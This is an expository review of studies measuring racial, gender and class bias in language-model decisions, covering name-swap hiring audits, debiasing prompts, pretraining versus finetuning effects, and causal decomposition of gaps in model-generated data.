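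No two résumés have exactly the same r, so the analyst has to summarise it, and every summary leaves something out. A short summary might omit the leadership role. A very detailed one can reveal whether the team is mentioned, which leaves no comparable résumés without it, and overlap fails. Lin and colleagues bound the resulting error:

|error| ≤ σ · ν · C_Y · C_D

σ is the typical error in predicting the score from the summary, and ν grows as overlap gets worse. The analyst has to choose the other two numbers, which describe how much the omitted text could explain about the score and about the presence of the feature.

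Lin and colleagues tested the method on Amazon reviews with an artificial outcome, so that they knew the true effects. Their estimates approached the true effects as the summary grew from two categories of words to nine. They also used Reddit posts to compare two weight-loss drugs, with a clinical trial as the benchmark. With most summaries, the estimated effect was in the right direction, but every confidence interval included zero.

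An auditor who can rewrite the résumés and run the model again does not need these estimates. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They used between 670 and 1,452 different full names per group. The male and female versions differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptive wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models estimated a salary for every version in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. The male versions received higher estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by between 1% and 2.8%.

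The researchers then separated the two kinds of cue on 300 of the résumés, using four models. Masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only four of them, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. In those four, an audit that attributed the whole gap to the applicant's stated identity would have overstated its effect by a factor of about 1.7 to 3. The wording could still disadvantage real women if people tend to describe them in less masculine terms, but an employer would need a different remedy.

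Even when two prompts differ only in a name, the names can still suggest different social classes, because the isolated effect separates a feature from the surrounding words but not from what the model associates with it.

### What happens when the cue changes

The causal consistency that Mossé and colleagues ask for would require different cues for race to have nearly the same effect. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues checked this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), using 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled that a user was Black or white through first names, an explicit statement, earlier conversations or African American English, and tested three models, including GPT-5.2. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues showed clear racial gaps in opposite directions.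 An auditor who relied on a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

The models' answers changed mostly because the prompt contained a name at all, whichever race the name suggested. The effects of Black names and white names had a correlation of about 0.99. The correlation was also about 0.99 between the effects of three lists with few names in common, each with 50 names for every combination of race and gender. This agreement between lists is therefore weak evidence that names reliably measure the effect of race.

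One reason may be that the models often did not connect the name with race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race from the same requests, it identified Black users 99% of the time from an explicit statement, but only 9% to 36% of the time from a name, depending on the list of names. Morla and colleagues found perfect recognition, but they showed the models full names alone. If a name-swap test finds no gap, the model may therefore treat the groups alike, or it may not have connected the names with race.

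OLMo 2, a small open model, never classified a user who wrote in African American English as Black, yet the dialect produced larger gaps in its answers than in the other two models' answers. The wording itself, rather than an inference about race, seems to have changed the advice.

Stating each attribute separately avoids some of these problems. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) did this in student profiles and measured how complex the models' explanations of maths and science problems were. Income made a difference more often than any other attribute, with richer students getting more complex explanations, while race and gender made no difference in most conditions. Hiring is a very different task, but if the same were true there, part of what name-swap tests attribute to race would be an effect of class. However, *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) suggests that explicit labels may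 be more likely than names to trigger stereotypes.

The effect of a name alone seems to be small in recent models. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage, using five names for each combination of race and gender. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than white names on a five-point scale. When the models ranked candidates, being listed first raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, which was at least as large as any demographic effect. The researchers acknowledge that the names they used cannot separate race from class, so an effect of one could in principle have offset an effect of the other.

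They also found a confounder in their own experiment. When they reworded the instructions, Black names seemed to do 0.32 points worse, but the Black names in that part of the experiment were on weaker applications. On the same applications, rewording changed the difference by only 0.01 points.

Their results also suggest that disclosure, the more promising remedy for simulated shoppers, would not suit an audit. When four candidates had the same application and only the names differed, the models ranked them equal every time. In a separate session, the models described 89% of such requests as tests of fairness or bias. They also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties do not prove that the models had a hidden preference, but they make it impossible to measure one. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore spread the names over applications of different quality, and the models then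 identified only 2% of the requests as fairness tests. A prompt announcing that the names were random would reveal the test again. The auditor would then learn how the model scores applicants when it has been told about a test, but no employer's prompt would mention one.

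## How do associations learned in pretraining reach a decision?

When a prompt leaves out an applicant's background, a model fills it in from associations it learned in training. Some of these associations reflect how society works, while others exist only in the text because of what people chose to write about.

### Associations that selection creates

Suppose gender and occupation are unrelated among a town's 400 workers. The local newspaper profiles every engineer in its technology supplement and every woman in its women's supplement.

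| | Workers in the town | Workers in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Male engineers | 100 | 100 |
| Female engineers | 100 | 100 |
| Male nurses | 100 | 0 |
| Female nurses | 100 | 100 |

Half of the men and half of the women in the town are engineers, but in the newspaper all of the men are engineers and still only half of the women. Every profile is accurate, and neither supplement's selection criteria combined gender and occupation. The association arises because the newspaper leaves out men who are not engineers.

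Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Fairness*, describe the original medical version, in which two unrelated diseases appear related in hospital data because every in-patient has a symptom of at least one of them. They argue that a similar effect occurs in training corpora. Writers more often pair "CEO" with men and "secretary" with women, so the actual corpus is a skewed subset of a hypothetical, ideally diverse one.

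But selection isn't the only way such an association can arise. Imagine a corpus of profiles in which 68% of the men and 32% of the women are engineers, and everyone else is a nurse. At least three different histories could have produced it:

- Selection: the town has 100 workers of each kind, but newspapers profile only 68 of the male engineers, 68 of the female nurses, 32 of the female engineers and 32 of the male nurses.
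- Confounding: newspapers profile everyone. Among 200 older workers, 80% are men and 80% are engineers. Among 200 younger workers, both figures are 20%. Gender and occupation are unrelated within each age group.
- A causal effect: newspapers profile everyone, and fewer women are engineers because engineering firms turn them away.

A model that saw only the gender and job in each profile would learn the same association in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Broader coverage would correct the selection bias, and stating people's ages would let a model account for the confounding. If firms turn women away, the text is accurate, and editing it would not affect whom they hire.

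Li and colleagues attribute occupational gender stereotypes to selection rather than to a causal relation or a common cause. This claim seems too strong, because men and women really are unevenly distributed across occupations. Their ideal corpus is what people would have written if there had been no historical discrimination, so they also count some real effects of discrimination as selection.

### The prompt as a second selection

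Li and colleagues draw one causal diagram for the corpus and another for the model. In the corpus, a scenario (such as hiring) and an entity (such as a secretary) determine facts that can be stated without mentioning gender. Other text mentions gender explicitly. A selection variable S links gender with particular entities and scenarios.

The diagram of the model contains the same variables, but in the form of internal representations that a user can neither observe nor set. The model's decision has two direct causes, the representation of the gender-free facts and the representation of the text that mentions gender. Gender can therefore influence the decision through explicit mentions or through supposedly neutral facts about an occupation that selection has linked with one gender.

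One example is a sentence about a driver who offered a teacher a ride, "but she had an accident on the way". "She" more plausibly refers to the driver, but a model may choose the teacher because it associates "she" with teaching.

In this account, the prompt acts on a further selection variable, "prompt properly considered" (PPC), rather than intervening on the model's representations. The model answers as if it had restricted itself to cases that fit the prompt. In the corpus of engineers and nurses, for example, a second selection could keep 32 profiles for each combination of gender and occupation, which would make gender and occupation unrelated among the remaining 128. A suitable prompt is supposed to have the same effect inside the model.

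Li and colleagues propose three kinds of prompt:

- A fact-first prompt has the model answer a gender-free question, such as whether the driver or the teacher is more likely to have had the accident. It then gives the model its own answer along with the original question.
- An equal-shares prompt tells the model to assume that men and women are equally represented among drivers and among teachers.
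- An ignore-gender prompt tells the model not to use gender information.

Li and colleagues prove a theorem about combining them. If the prompts make gender independent of the representations they target, then

Y ⊥ X | S = 1, PPC = 1

where ⊥ means "is independent of". The proof relies on both direct causes of the decision being independent of gender. Strictly, this is not enough, because two variables can each be independent of gender and still reveal it together. Suppose each is a fair coin toss and the person is a woman exactly when the coins match. Neither coin alone gives any information about gender, but together they determine it. The theorem needs the two causes to be jointly independent of gender.

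### What the prompts achieved

The main experiment used WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two workers. The pronoun matches the gender stereotype for the correct worker's job in some sentences and contradicts it in others. The experiment measured bias as the difference in accuracy between these two groups. The table shows this difference in percentage points for the harder sentences, which require knowledge of the world.

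| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 36.2 | 31.1 | 24.6 | 15.5 |
| "Think step by step" | 34.1 | 28.5 | 21.0 | 11.3 |
| 16 worked examples | 47.8 | 47.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 |
| Fact-first and equal-shares | 0.7 | 11.9 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The combined prompt reduced the gap the most for every model, but a smaller gap did not always mean better answers. GPT-4's accuracy on sentences that go against the stereotype rose from 82.5% to 94.6%, and its accuracy on the others fell by only about a point. Claude 2's accuracy rose from 67.6% to 74.1% on sentences that go against the stereotype but fell from 92.1% to 75.2% on the others, so it made more mistakes overall. On easier sentences, which grammar alone can resolve, Claude 2's gap shrank by less than one point while its accuracy fell by more than eleven points on both kinds. A likely reason is that the fact-first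 prompt passes on the model's answer to the gender-free question even when that answer is wrong.

Li and colleagues also counted the cases in which a model answered the gender-free question correctly but the original question incorrectly, which suggests that gender misled it. On the harder sentences that go against the stereotype, GPT-4 made this error 26.9% of the time with no extra prompt, 25.8% with the equal-shares prompt, 5.3% with the fact-first prompt and 1.8% with both. This breakdown implies a default accuracy of about 71% on these sentences, not the 82.5% in the main comparison, so it may overstate the default errors. On Claude 2, the ignore-gender prompt used alone widened the gap to 27.8 points, from 24.6 with the plain question.

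Li and colleagues ran a second test on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about people from different social groups, using the versions of the questions that give enough information to answer them. Combining the fact-first prompt with an instruction to ignore the social category raised GPT-4's accuracy from 68.4% to 97.6% on questions involving socio-economic status, and from 90.2% to 99.1% on those involving race.

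The third test, Discrim-Eval, is closest to hiring. It has 70 scenarios in which someone needs a yes-or-no decision, for example on a loan, and varies the person's age, gender and race. No single instruction against discrimination worked best for every model and attribute. Adding the model's decision on a version of the scenario without demographic details reduced the remaining differences between groups.

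Where Li and colleagues tested the prompts separately, the fact-first prompt produced most of the improvement. It gives the model an answer that the model reached without seeing the person's gender, and the model may just repeat it. An employer could achieve the same thing by having the model score an anonymised résumé and never showing it the name. The prompt can be useful in practice, but its success is weak evidence that it closed a causal path inside the model.

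### Does the model condition on the prompt?

The theorem assumes that a well-trained model always takes the prompt into account in the way the diagram describes. The equal-shares prompt tests this assumption directly. If GPT-4 had conditioned on drivers and teachers being equally likely to be women, "she" should no longer have favoured the teacher, but these errors fell by only about one percentage point.

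GPT-3.5 responded more strongly, with a fall from 39.8% to 32.0%. Li and colleagues also varied the shares that GPT-3.5 was told to assume. Their example of the most extreme prompt says that every physician and every secretary is a woman. Errors of this kind became more common as the researchers weakened the instruction. The instruction therefore had some effect, but a model that conditioned on it exactly would already have stopped favouring either worker when told that the shares were equal.

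The claim that a prompt leaves internal representations unchanged is also misleading, because the model computes its activations from the prompt. A simpler way to describe the experiments is to treat the prompt as an input that researchers vary. The theorem's guarantee depends on the selection account, though the measured improvements do not.

### Should decisions be independent of gender?

Li and colleagues define an unbiased decision as one that is independent of the social category. For the invented hiring company, men and women would need to have the same distribution of scores. The 12-point gap would have to disappear, including the parts that come from experience and age, even if an auditor had permitted both.

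This problem doesn't arise in WinoBias, because the researchers change only the pronoun. Gender is unrelated to the rest of the sentence, so a model that ignores the pronoun gives answers that are independent of gender. The company's model already scores only experience, but experience differs between the male and female applicants, so a prompt that made the model ignore gender completely would leave the whole 12-point gap in place. To make the scores independent of gender, the model would have to treat men and women with the same experience differently.

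Li and colleagues allow for "neutral dependence", such as the use of gender in medical treatment, and say that their diagrams can accommodate it, but the theorem has no exception for it. An auditor who permits the path through experience would have to replace independence with a condition on only the forbidden paths, and then find a prompt that affects only those paths.

### How well do models know the true rates?

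In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether models know how common various characteristics are in the US population, which bears on whether a model's associations can be defended as accurate. Their benchmark has 169 tasks based on ten sources, including the census, health surveys, labour statistics and arrest records.

They asked the questions in two ways. In the first, they asked about a person, for example whether someone aged 16 has ever used marijuana, and read the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. If "yes" has probability 0.01 and "no" has 0.03, with the rest on other tokens, the model's implied rate is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03) = 25%. In the second, they asked directly for the probability and had the model choose from a list of ranges.

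The score compares the model's error with the error of an uninformed guess:

score = 100 × max(1 − model's error / guess's error, 0)

The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and assigned probabilities of all answers. Suppose 80% of people in an occupation are women and the uninformed guess is 50%, which gives an error of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. A model that assigns 95% has an error of 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3 and scores 50. A model that assigns 65% also scores 50, although it understates the stereotype and the first model exaggerates it.

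When the questions were about a person, the best models averaged 22 points on tasks that gave one characteristic, such as age, and 17 on tasks that gave two to five. Asking for probabilities directly raised these scores to 41 and 33. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025, did better than the open models on a subset of 63 of the harder tasks. But giving the overall rate as the answer for every subgroup would score 46 on that subset. Plečko and colleagues note that if this baseline were set as zero, every model they tested would score near zero. Web search did not help GPT-4.1 on eleven tasks where it had scored zero.

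These results undermine the defence that the associations are accurate, at least for the models tested. They don't show whether the errors generally exaggerate or understate group differences, which matters more for fairness. Even if the associations were accurate, that would not be a sufficient defence. If 20% of engineers are women, an employer still can't tell from that figure whether a particular woman with an engineering degree and ten years of experience is good at the job.

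### Pretraining or later training?

The later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant could add biases, remove them or make existing ones more visible.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and finetuning by swapping the finetuning data between models. They finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each combination with three random seeds, which gave twelve finetuned models.

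The researchers then measured 32 cognitive biases by comparing each model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to one that should trigger the bias. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked what percentage to allocate to some purpose, either directly or after asking whether it would be more than 74%. They then compared the models' 32 scores to see which models were similar.

Models with the same pretraining resembled one another more than models with the same instruction data did. On a standard measure of how well groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random grouping. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained showed the same pattern.

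Even at 0.104, the groups overlap considerably. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining data, so the experiment cannot show that the data alone explains the similarity. Stereotyping is among the 32 biases, but most of them, such as anchoring and loss aversion, have nothing to do with social groups.

A larger study of hiring seems to point the other way. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, had 29 models choose between pairs of invented applicants for 177 occupations. The résumés stated each applicant's gender, race and disability status. Models trained further after pretraining selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black applicants 8% more often than white ones, but disabled applicants 6% less often than applicants without disabilities.

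The researchers compared ten of these models with their pretrained versions. Later training increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black applicants by 413%, and the penalty for disabled applicants by 152%. However, the pretrained versions hardly responded to qualifications either, and later training increased the weight on every qualification by 235% to 352%.

Much of the increase may therefore reflect models starting to respond to the résumé at all. The advantage for women became about 5.0 times as large, while the weights on qualifications became 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. Relative to qualifications, the advantages for women and Black applicants grew by roughly 10% to 50%. The disability penalty became only 2.5 times as large, so it shrank by at least a quarter relative to qualifications. These ratios are rough because the pretrained effects were so small.

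The two studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the pretrained models already leaned, on average, in the same directions as the models with later training. Later training made these leanings affect decisions far more. But imitation of human hiring does not easily explain their direction. Wang and colleagues cite field experiments in which employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants, whereas most of the models with later training favoured Black applicants.

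They suggest that the later training data may cause the different treatment of disability. They examined 110,295 safety examples used to train Olmo 3, a model with openly published data. Content advocating equality for disabled people was 34% less common than similar content about gender and 40% less common than similar content about race. The explanation is plausible, but this comparison shows only a correlation. Researchers could test it by adding more examples about disability, repeating the training and checking whether the penalty shrinks.

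### Stereotypes about invented groups

A model can also form a stereotype while it is in use. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had models act as hiring consultants in a fictional city with four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, one person from each group applied for a job. The model chose one and was told whether the hire succeeded. The model was not told that every hire had a 90% chance of success, whatever the group or job.

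The 20 jobs fell into four classes according to how warm and how competent people consider those who do them. Doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors are examples of the four. Wu and colleagues measured how far a model sorted the groups into different classes with a stratification index:

index = 2 − average over groups of H(p)

Here p gives the shares of a group's hires that fall into each of the four classes, and H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p is the entropy of those shares. If the hires are spread evenly over the classes, the entropy is 2 and the group adds nothing to the index. If they all fall into one class, the entropy is 0. The index therefore runs from 0 for no sorting to 2 for complete sorting.

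| Decision-maker | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Fair random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B, with written reasoning | 0.89 |
| Average of the newest models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above zero because 40 hires are too few to spread evenly by chance. Newer and larger models generally sorted the groups more than their predecessors did, despite scoring better on BBQ.

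To check whether the invented names had associations from pretraining, Wu and colleagues measured how much each group's jobs varied between runs. This variation averaged 0.52 for the models and 0.47 for people, which suggests that different stereotypes formed in different runs. Claude Sonnet 4 is a partial exception, since its figure was only 0.30 when it answered directly. Some of its sorting may have come from a stable preference for certain names or for their position in the prompt, which always listed the groups in the same order.

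The mechanism is another form of selection, because the model receives results only for the people it hires. Suppose a Tufa succeeds as a doctor and the model keeps hiring Tufa doctors. Nine out of ten succeed, so the record in the prompt fills with successful Tufa doctors and contains nothing about how Weki doctors would have done.

In the basic game this does not hurt the employer's results, since every applicant is equally likely to succeed. Wu and colleagues therefore also tried a version in which the groups' chances of success in each class of job were 90%, 85%, 80% and 75%. After 40 rounds, the two models tested named the best group for a class of job only 26.3% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected by chance, and doubling the number of rounds did not help.

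The game exaggerates the problem in one respect, because the model is told nothing about the applicants except their group. In a similar task about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education reduced the index by an average of 0.70, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape reduced it by 0.42. A résumé contains much more relevant information, and real employers may wait months to learn whether a hire has worked out. But a company that gave its model a running record of earlier hires could create the same kind of feedback. A name-swap test on single prompts without that record would not detect it.

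Telling the models to be fair only sometimes reduced the sorting. Offering the model a bonus of 1/(1 + n) for each hire worked better, where n is the number of people from the same group it had already hired for that class of job. With the bonus, almost all the models sorted the groups less than random assignment would, with Gemini the main exception. But the bonus works by making the applicant's group part of the decision, so an auditor who forbids any direct effect of group membership would have to reject it.

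## How do a model's assumed causes differ from those in the population?

A model can reproduce a gap between two groups but get its causes wrong. It might write stories in which women earn less than men by the right amount, but only because the women have less education, while real women earn less than men with the same education. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, measures such differences by dividing a gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts, separately for survey data and model-generated text.

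### What a generative model supplies

The hypothetical company's model supplies only the equation for the score in the causal diagram. The applicants' ages and experience are determined outside the model. The same is true of any ordinary predictor, such as a program that estimates who will repay a loan.

A generative model can also supply the other equations. When it writes a résumé for a 32-year-old woman, it has to generate her amount of experience. When the prompt asks only for a story about a job applicant, it also has to generate the applicant's gender and age.

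Plečko represents this with a switch, S, that has an arrow to every variable in the standard fairness model. At 0, a variable gets its values from the population, and at 1 it gets them from the model. Let i be the setting for X and Z, j the setting for W, and k the setting for Y. With race as the protected attribute, the three parts of the gap are

direct(i, j, k) = Σ (Eᵏ[Y | minority, z, w] − Eᵏ[Y | white, z, w]) · Pʲ(w | white, z) · Pⁱ(z | white)

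indirect(i, j, k) = Σ Eᵏ[Y | minority, z, w] · (Pʲ(w | minority, z) − Pʲ(w | white, z)) · Pⁱ(z | white)

spurious(i, j, k) = Σ Eᵏ[Y | minority, z, w] · Pʲ(w | minority, z) · (Pⁱ(z | minority) − Pⁱ(z | white))

These are the usual formulas, except that each factor can come from a different source. The setting (0, 0, 0) describes the real population, and (1, 1, 1) describes one generated entirely by the model.

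Plečko's theorem states that the model's gap minus the population's gap equals the sum of the changes in the three parts, and that each change can be split into three steps. For the direct part, the steps are

- replacing the outcome: direct(0, 0, 1) − direct(0, 0, 0)
- replacing the mediators: direct(0, 1, 1) − direct(0, 0, 1)
- replacing race and the confounders: direct(1, 1, 1) − direct(0, 1, 1)

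The proof is short because the intermediate terms cancel. Each of the three parts has three steps, which gives nine numbers. An ordinary predictor replaces only the outcome, so six of the nine are zero.

As with the basic decomposition, the order of the steps can change the numbers. Plečko's order is convenient because a model can easily continue a real person's record. To place a person invented by the model in the real world, an analyst would have to estimate how that person's education, income and so on would have turned out.

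New mediators can change the direct part even when race makes the same difference at each level of education, because they change the mix of education levels. Suppose that in a model's stories, minority graduates are 10 points more likely to use marijuana than white graduates, while minority non-graduates are 10 points less likely to use it than white non-graduates. If 40% of the white people in the survey are graduates, the direct part is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 points. If the model makes 70% of its white characters graduates, the direct part is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = +4 points.

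### From a survey row to an estimate

One of Plečko's three datasets is the National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) for 2023. X is race, with white adults in one group and Black and Hispanic adults in the other. Z is age and sex, W is education and income, and Y is marijuana use in the past month. Take a row that describes a white woman aged 30 to 34:

1. The prompt gives her age, sex and race, and lists the possible values for education, income and marijuana use. It asks for a story of under 200 words about an adult living in the United States in 2023 that mentions every fact exactly once.
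2. The model writes the story. In the paper's example it calls her Sarah and gives her a bachelor's degree, an income of $50,000 to $74,999 and some marijuana use within the last month.
3. An annotator, the open model Llama 3.3 70B, reads the story and answers a multiple-choice question about each fact that the prompt left open. The program records the most probable option, so all the randomness comes from the story.
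4. Her real race, age and sex, together with the invented education, income and marijuana use, become one row of a new table.

This procedure replaces the mediators and the outcome. Plečko replaces only the outcome by adding the woman's real education and income to the prompt. He replaces everything by removing all the personal details, so that the model generates the whole person.

The same calculation then works on each table. Its hardest term is again the average outcome that white people would have if they were treated as minority people but kept their own education and income. When all the data come from one table, Plečko's estimator simplifies to

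(A + B) / number of white people

A = Σ over white people of μ(z, w)

B = Σ over minority people of (Y − μ(z, w)) · P(white | z, w) / P(minority | z, w)

μ(z, w) is the predicted outcome for a minority person with characteristics z and w. A applies the prediction to every white person. B corrects it using the prediction errors for actual minority people, giving more weight to those whose characteristics are typical of white people. The estimate is reliable in large samples if either the predictions or the weights are correct. Poor overlap makes the weights very large and widens the confidence interval.

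### Ten models and three surveys

Plečko drew 8,192 rows from each survey and gave the same rows to ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models ranged in size from about 4 billion parameters (Gemma 3 4B) to 70 billion (Llama 3.3 70B). Plečko left out closed models because of the cost.

The table gives the real-world figures in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. BRFSS is a telephone health survey, and the American Community Survey (ACS) comes from the Census Bureau. A positive number means the outcome is more common in the protected group.

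| Survey and outcome | Z | W | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSDUH: marijuana use, by race | Age, sex | Education, income | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 0.2 ± 0.7 | 1.8 ± 1.0 |
| BRFSS: diabetes, by race | Age, sex | Education, income, body mass index, exercise | 5.7 ± 2.0 | 2.7 ± 1.3 | −5.2 ± 1.3 |
| ACS: salary under $50,000, by sex | Age, race, region | Education, hours, type of employer | 10.4 ± 1.9 | 0.3 ± 1.3 | 0.5 ± 2.7 |

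Each model has 27 effects, one for every combination of survey, part of the gap and stage of replacement. In Plečko's terms, a model amplifies an effect if it makes the effect larger in the same direction, dampens it if it makes the effect smaller, and reverses it if it changes the effect's sign. Depending on the model, 15% to 44% of effects were amplified, 30% to 59% dampened and 7% to 44% reversed. Qwen 3.5 27B reversed the most, while the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B was one of the two models that reversed the fewest.

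These shares seem to include the effects that favour the protected group, although Plečko describes them as shares of the effects that disadvantage it. Each model has only 21 effects that disadvantage the group, and figures such as 7% and 44% are possible with a total of 27 but not with 21.

A more serious problem is that three of the nine real-world effects are too close to zero for the surveys to determine their sign. If the true indirect effect on marijuana use is −0.1 rather than +0.2, a model that appears to reverse the effect has the sign right. Each model's percentages include these three effects, so the individual cases are more informative than the totals.

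The categories also don't show whether a model is fair. A model that exactly reproduced the 10.4-point direct effect on women's salaries would count as faithful to the population, although that effect may well include discrimination. Fidelity is desirable in a tool that estimates disease risk, but less so in one that suggests salaries. Okanović and colleagues go on to correct the attributes that a model generates.

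### Two reversals

The clearest case is Gemma 3 27B on marijuana use. The last column adds up the three parts.

| Source of the data | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 0.2 ± 0.7 | 1.8 ± 1.0 | −1.8 |
| Model's outcome | −1.8 ± 2.7 | −1.1 ± 1.2 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Model's mediators and outcome | 4.3 ± 2.9 | −0.4 ± 1.8 | 6.7 ± 3.2 | 10.6 |
| Everything from the model | −1.0 ± 8.3 | 1.0 ± 4.9 | 5.8 ± 8.9 | 5.8 |

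In the survey, minority adults use marijuana slightly less than white adults. When Gemma supplies everyone's education, income and marijuana use, the minority adults' rate of use is about 11 points higher than the white adults'. More than half of that gap is spurious. The ages and sexes still come from the survey at this stage, so marijuana use must depend on age and sex more strongly in Gemma's stories than in reality.

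Plečko concludes that Gemma encodes a stereotyped belief about minorities. The direct effect moved by 8.1 points, far more than sampling error, so the shift is unlikely to be chance even though Plečko picked this case from a large number of results. But the effect becomes positive only when Gemma also generates the education and income. When Gemma received people's real education and income, the direct effect was −1.8 points, which is compatible with zero and with the survey. When it generated everything, the interval was too wide to support any conclusion.

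The jump between the second and third rows may have another explanation. The theorem assumes the model's outcome mechanism is the same in both, but the prompts differ. One prompt gives Gemma the person's education and income, while the other has Gemma generate them in the same story as the marijuana use. Gemma might therefore give different answers for people with identical characteristics. Comparing marijuana use for matching people in the two tables would show how much of the 6.1-point increase comes from the change of prompt.

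The direct effect of race on diabetes was +5.7 points in the survey but −1.8 ± 1.6 when Qwen 3.5 27B invented everything. Most of the change came from Qwen's outcome mechanism, which alone reduced the effect to 0.2. The disappearance of the effect is well supported, but the evidence that it became negative is much weaker, because the interval only just excludes zero and this was one of 270 estimates. There is stronger evidence that the indirect effect became negative, as it fell from +2.7 to −6.3 ± 1.5. Most of that fall came in the last step, when Qwen also invented people's race, age and sex.

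Plečko also compared pairs of models by adding up the absolute differences between their 27 effects. Models from the same developer differed by 0.80 on average, compared with 0.76 for random groupings (p = 0.62). The most similar pair, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, came from different developers and had a total difference of 0.35, or about 1.3 points per effect.

This does not contradict Itzhak and colleagues' result on pretraining, because they compared models that started from the same pretrained parameters, and siblings of different sizes start from different ones. The test also had only four pairs of siblings. In one pair, DeepSeek 7B and DeepSeek-R1 32B, the larger model is a version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained further.

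### Mistakes by the annotator

Llama 3.3 70B annotates all the generated data and is also one of the ten models under test. A person checked its annotations by reading the stories for 140 randomly chosen facts, about 14 per model. The text was inconclusive for 4.9% of the facts, and for the rest the person and Llama agreed 96.4% of the time. Plečko considers this agreement high enough to treat the annotations as faithful to the text.

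Whether the annotator is accurate enough depends on which stories it gets wrong. If it misrecorded marijuana use in 3.6% of stories, with the same error rate for users and non-users of every race, a gap of 10 points would shrink to 9.3. But suppose 15% of people in both groups use marijuana in the stories, and the annotator's only mistake is to record 5% of minority non-users as users. This would create a false gap of 0.05 × 85 = 4.25 points, as large as Gemma's direct effect. If a third of the stories are about minority people, the annotator would still be right in 98.6% of all stories.

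Such errors are well known from studies that use language models to label text. According to *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026), later estimates can be biased even when more than 90% of the labels are correct. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that prestige cues alone shifted annotations by 12 to 13 points and that errors of this kind can exaggerate or even reverse a relationship.

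Inconclusive stories are a particular worry because the example prompt for the annotator has no option for "not stated". When a story leaves out someone's education, the annotator has to guess, and its own associations are then attributed to another model. Errors in the mediators also matter because the part of an indirect effect that runs through misread education is counted as part of the direct effect.

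Plečko's check cannot rule any of this out. It pools all the variables and does not report accuracy by race. It also covers only marijuana stories in which the model invented everything, whereas Gemma's direct effect reversed at a different stage. A better check would have people read a random sample of stories from that stage for each racial group. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes estimators that use such a sample to correct the results from all the annotations, as long as the researchers know each story's chance of selection. If human readers are too expensive, the method in *Debiased Inference* combines at least three imperfect annotators instead.

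### What the surveys leave out

The real-world figures are estimates too. SAMHSA's *Key Substance Use and Mental Health Indicators in the United States* (2024), the official report on the NSDUH, gives an overall response rate of 12.3%. The survey excludes people in jails and other institutions, and homeless people who are not in shelters.

Respondents also report their own drug use. Johnson (2014), in *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys*, cites a review of 36 US studies that consistently found less reliable and less valid answers among racial and ethnic minorities. Suppose 16% of both white and minority respondents use marijuana, all the white users admit it, and a quarter of the minority users deny it. The survey would then show a difference of 4 points, about the size of the direct effect that Gemma reversed. A quarter is a high rate of denial, but a rate of one eighth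 would account for enough of the effect to bring zero within its confidence interval.

A causal diagram can also leave out common causes. The marijuana diagram has no variable for where people live, although marijuana laws and racial make-up both differ between states. In an analysis of opioid misuse, SAMHSA found that geographic and other sociodemographic characteristics may explain some of the differences between racial groups. The survey's direct effect of −3.8 may therefore partly reflect geography.

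When the model supplies only the outcome, the generated data have no hidden causes such as geography, because nothing about the person outside the prompt can affect the model's answer. The model and the survey could then differ even if the model reproduced the effect of race exactly, because only the survey figure includes the influence of geography.

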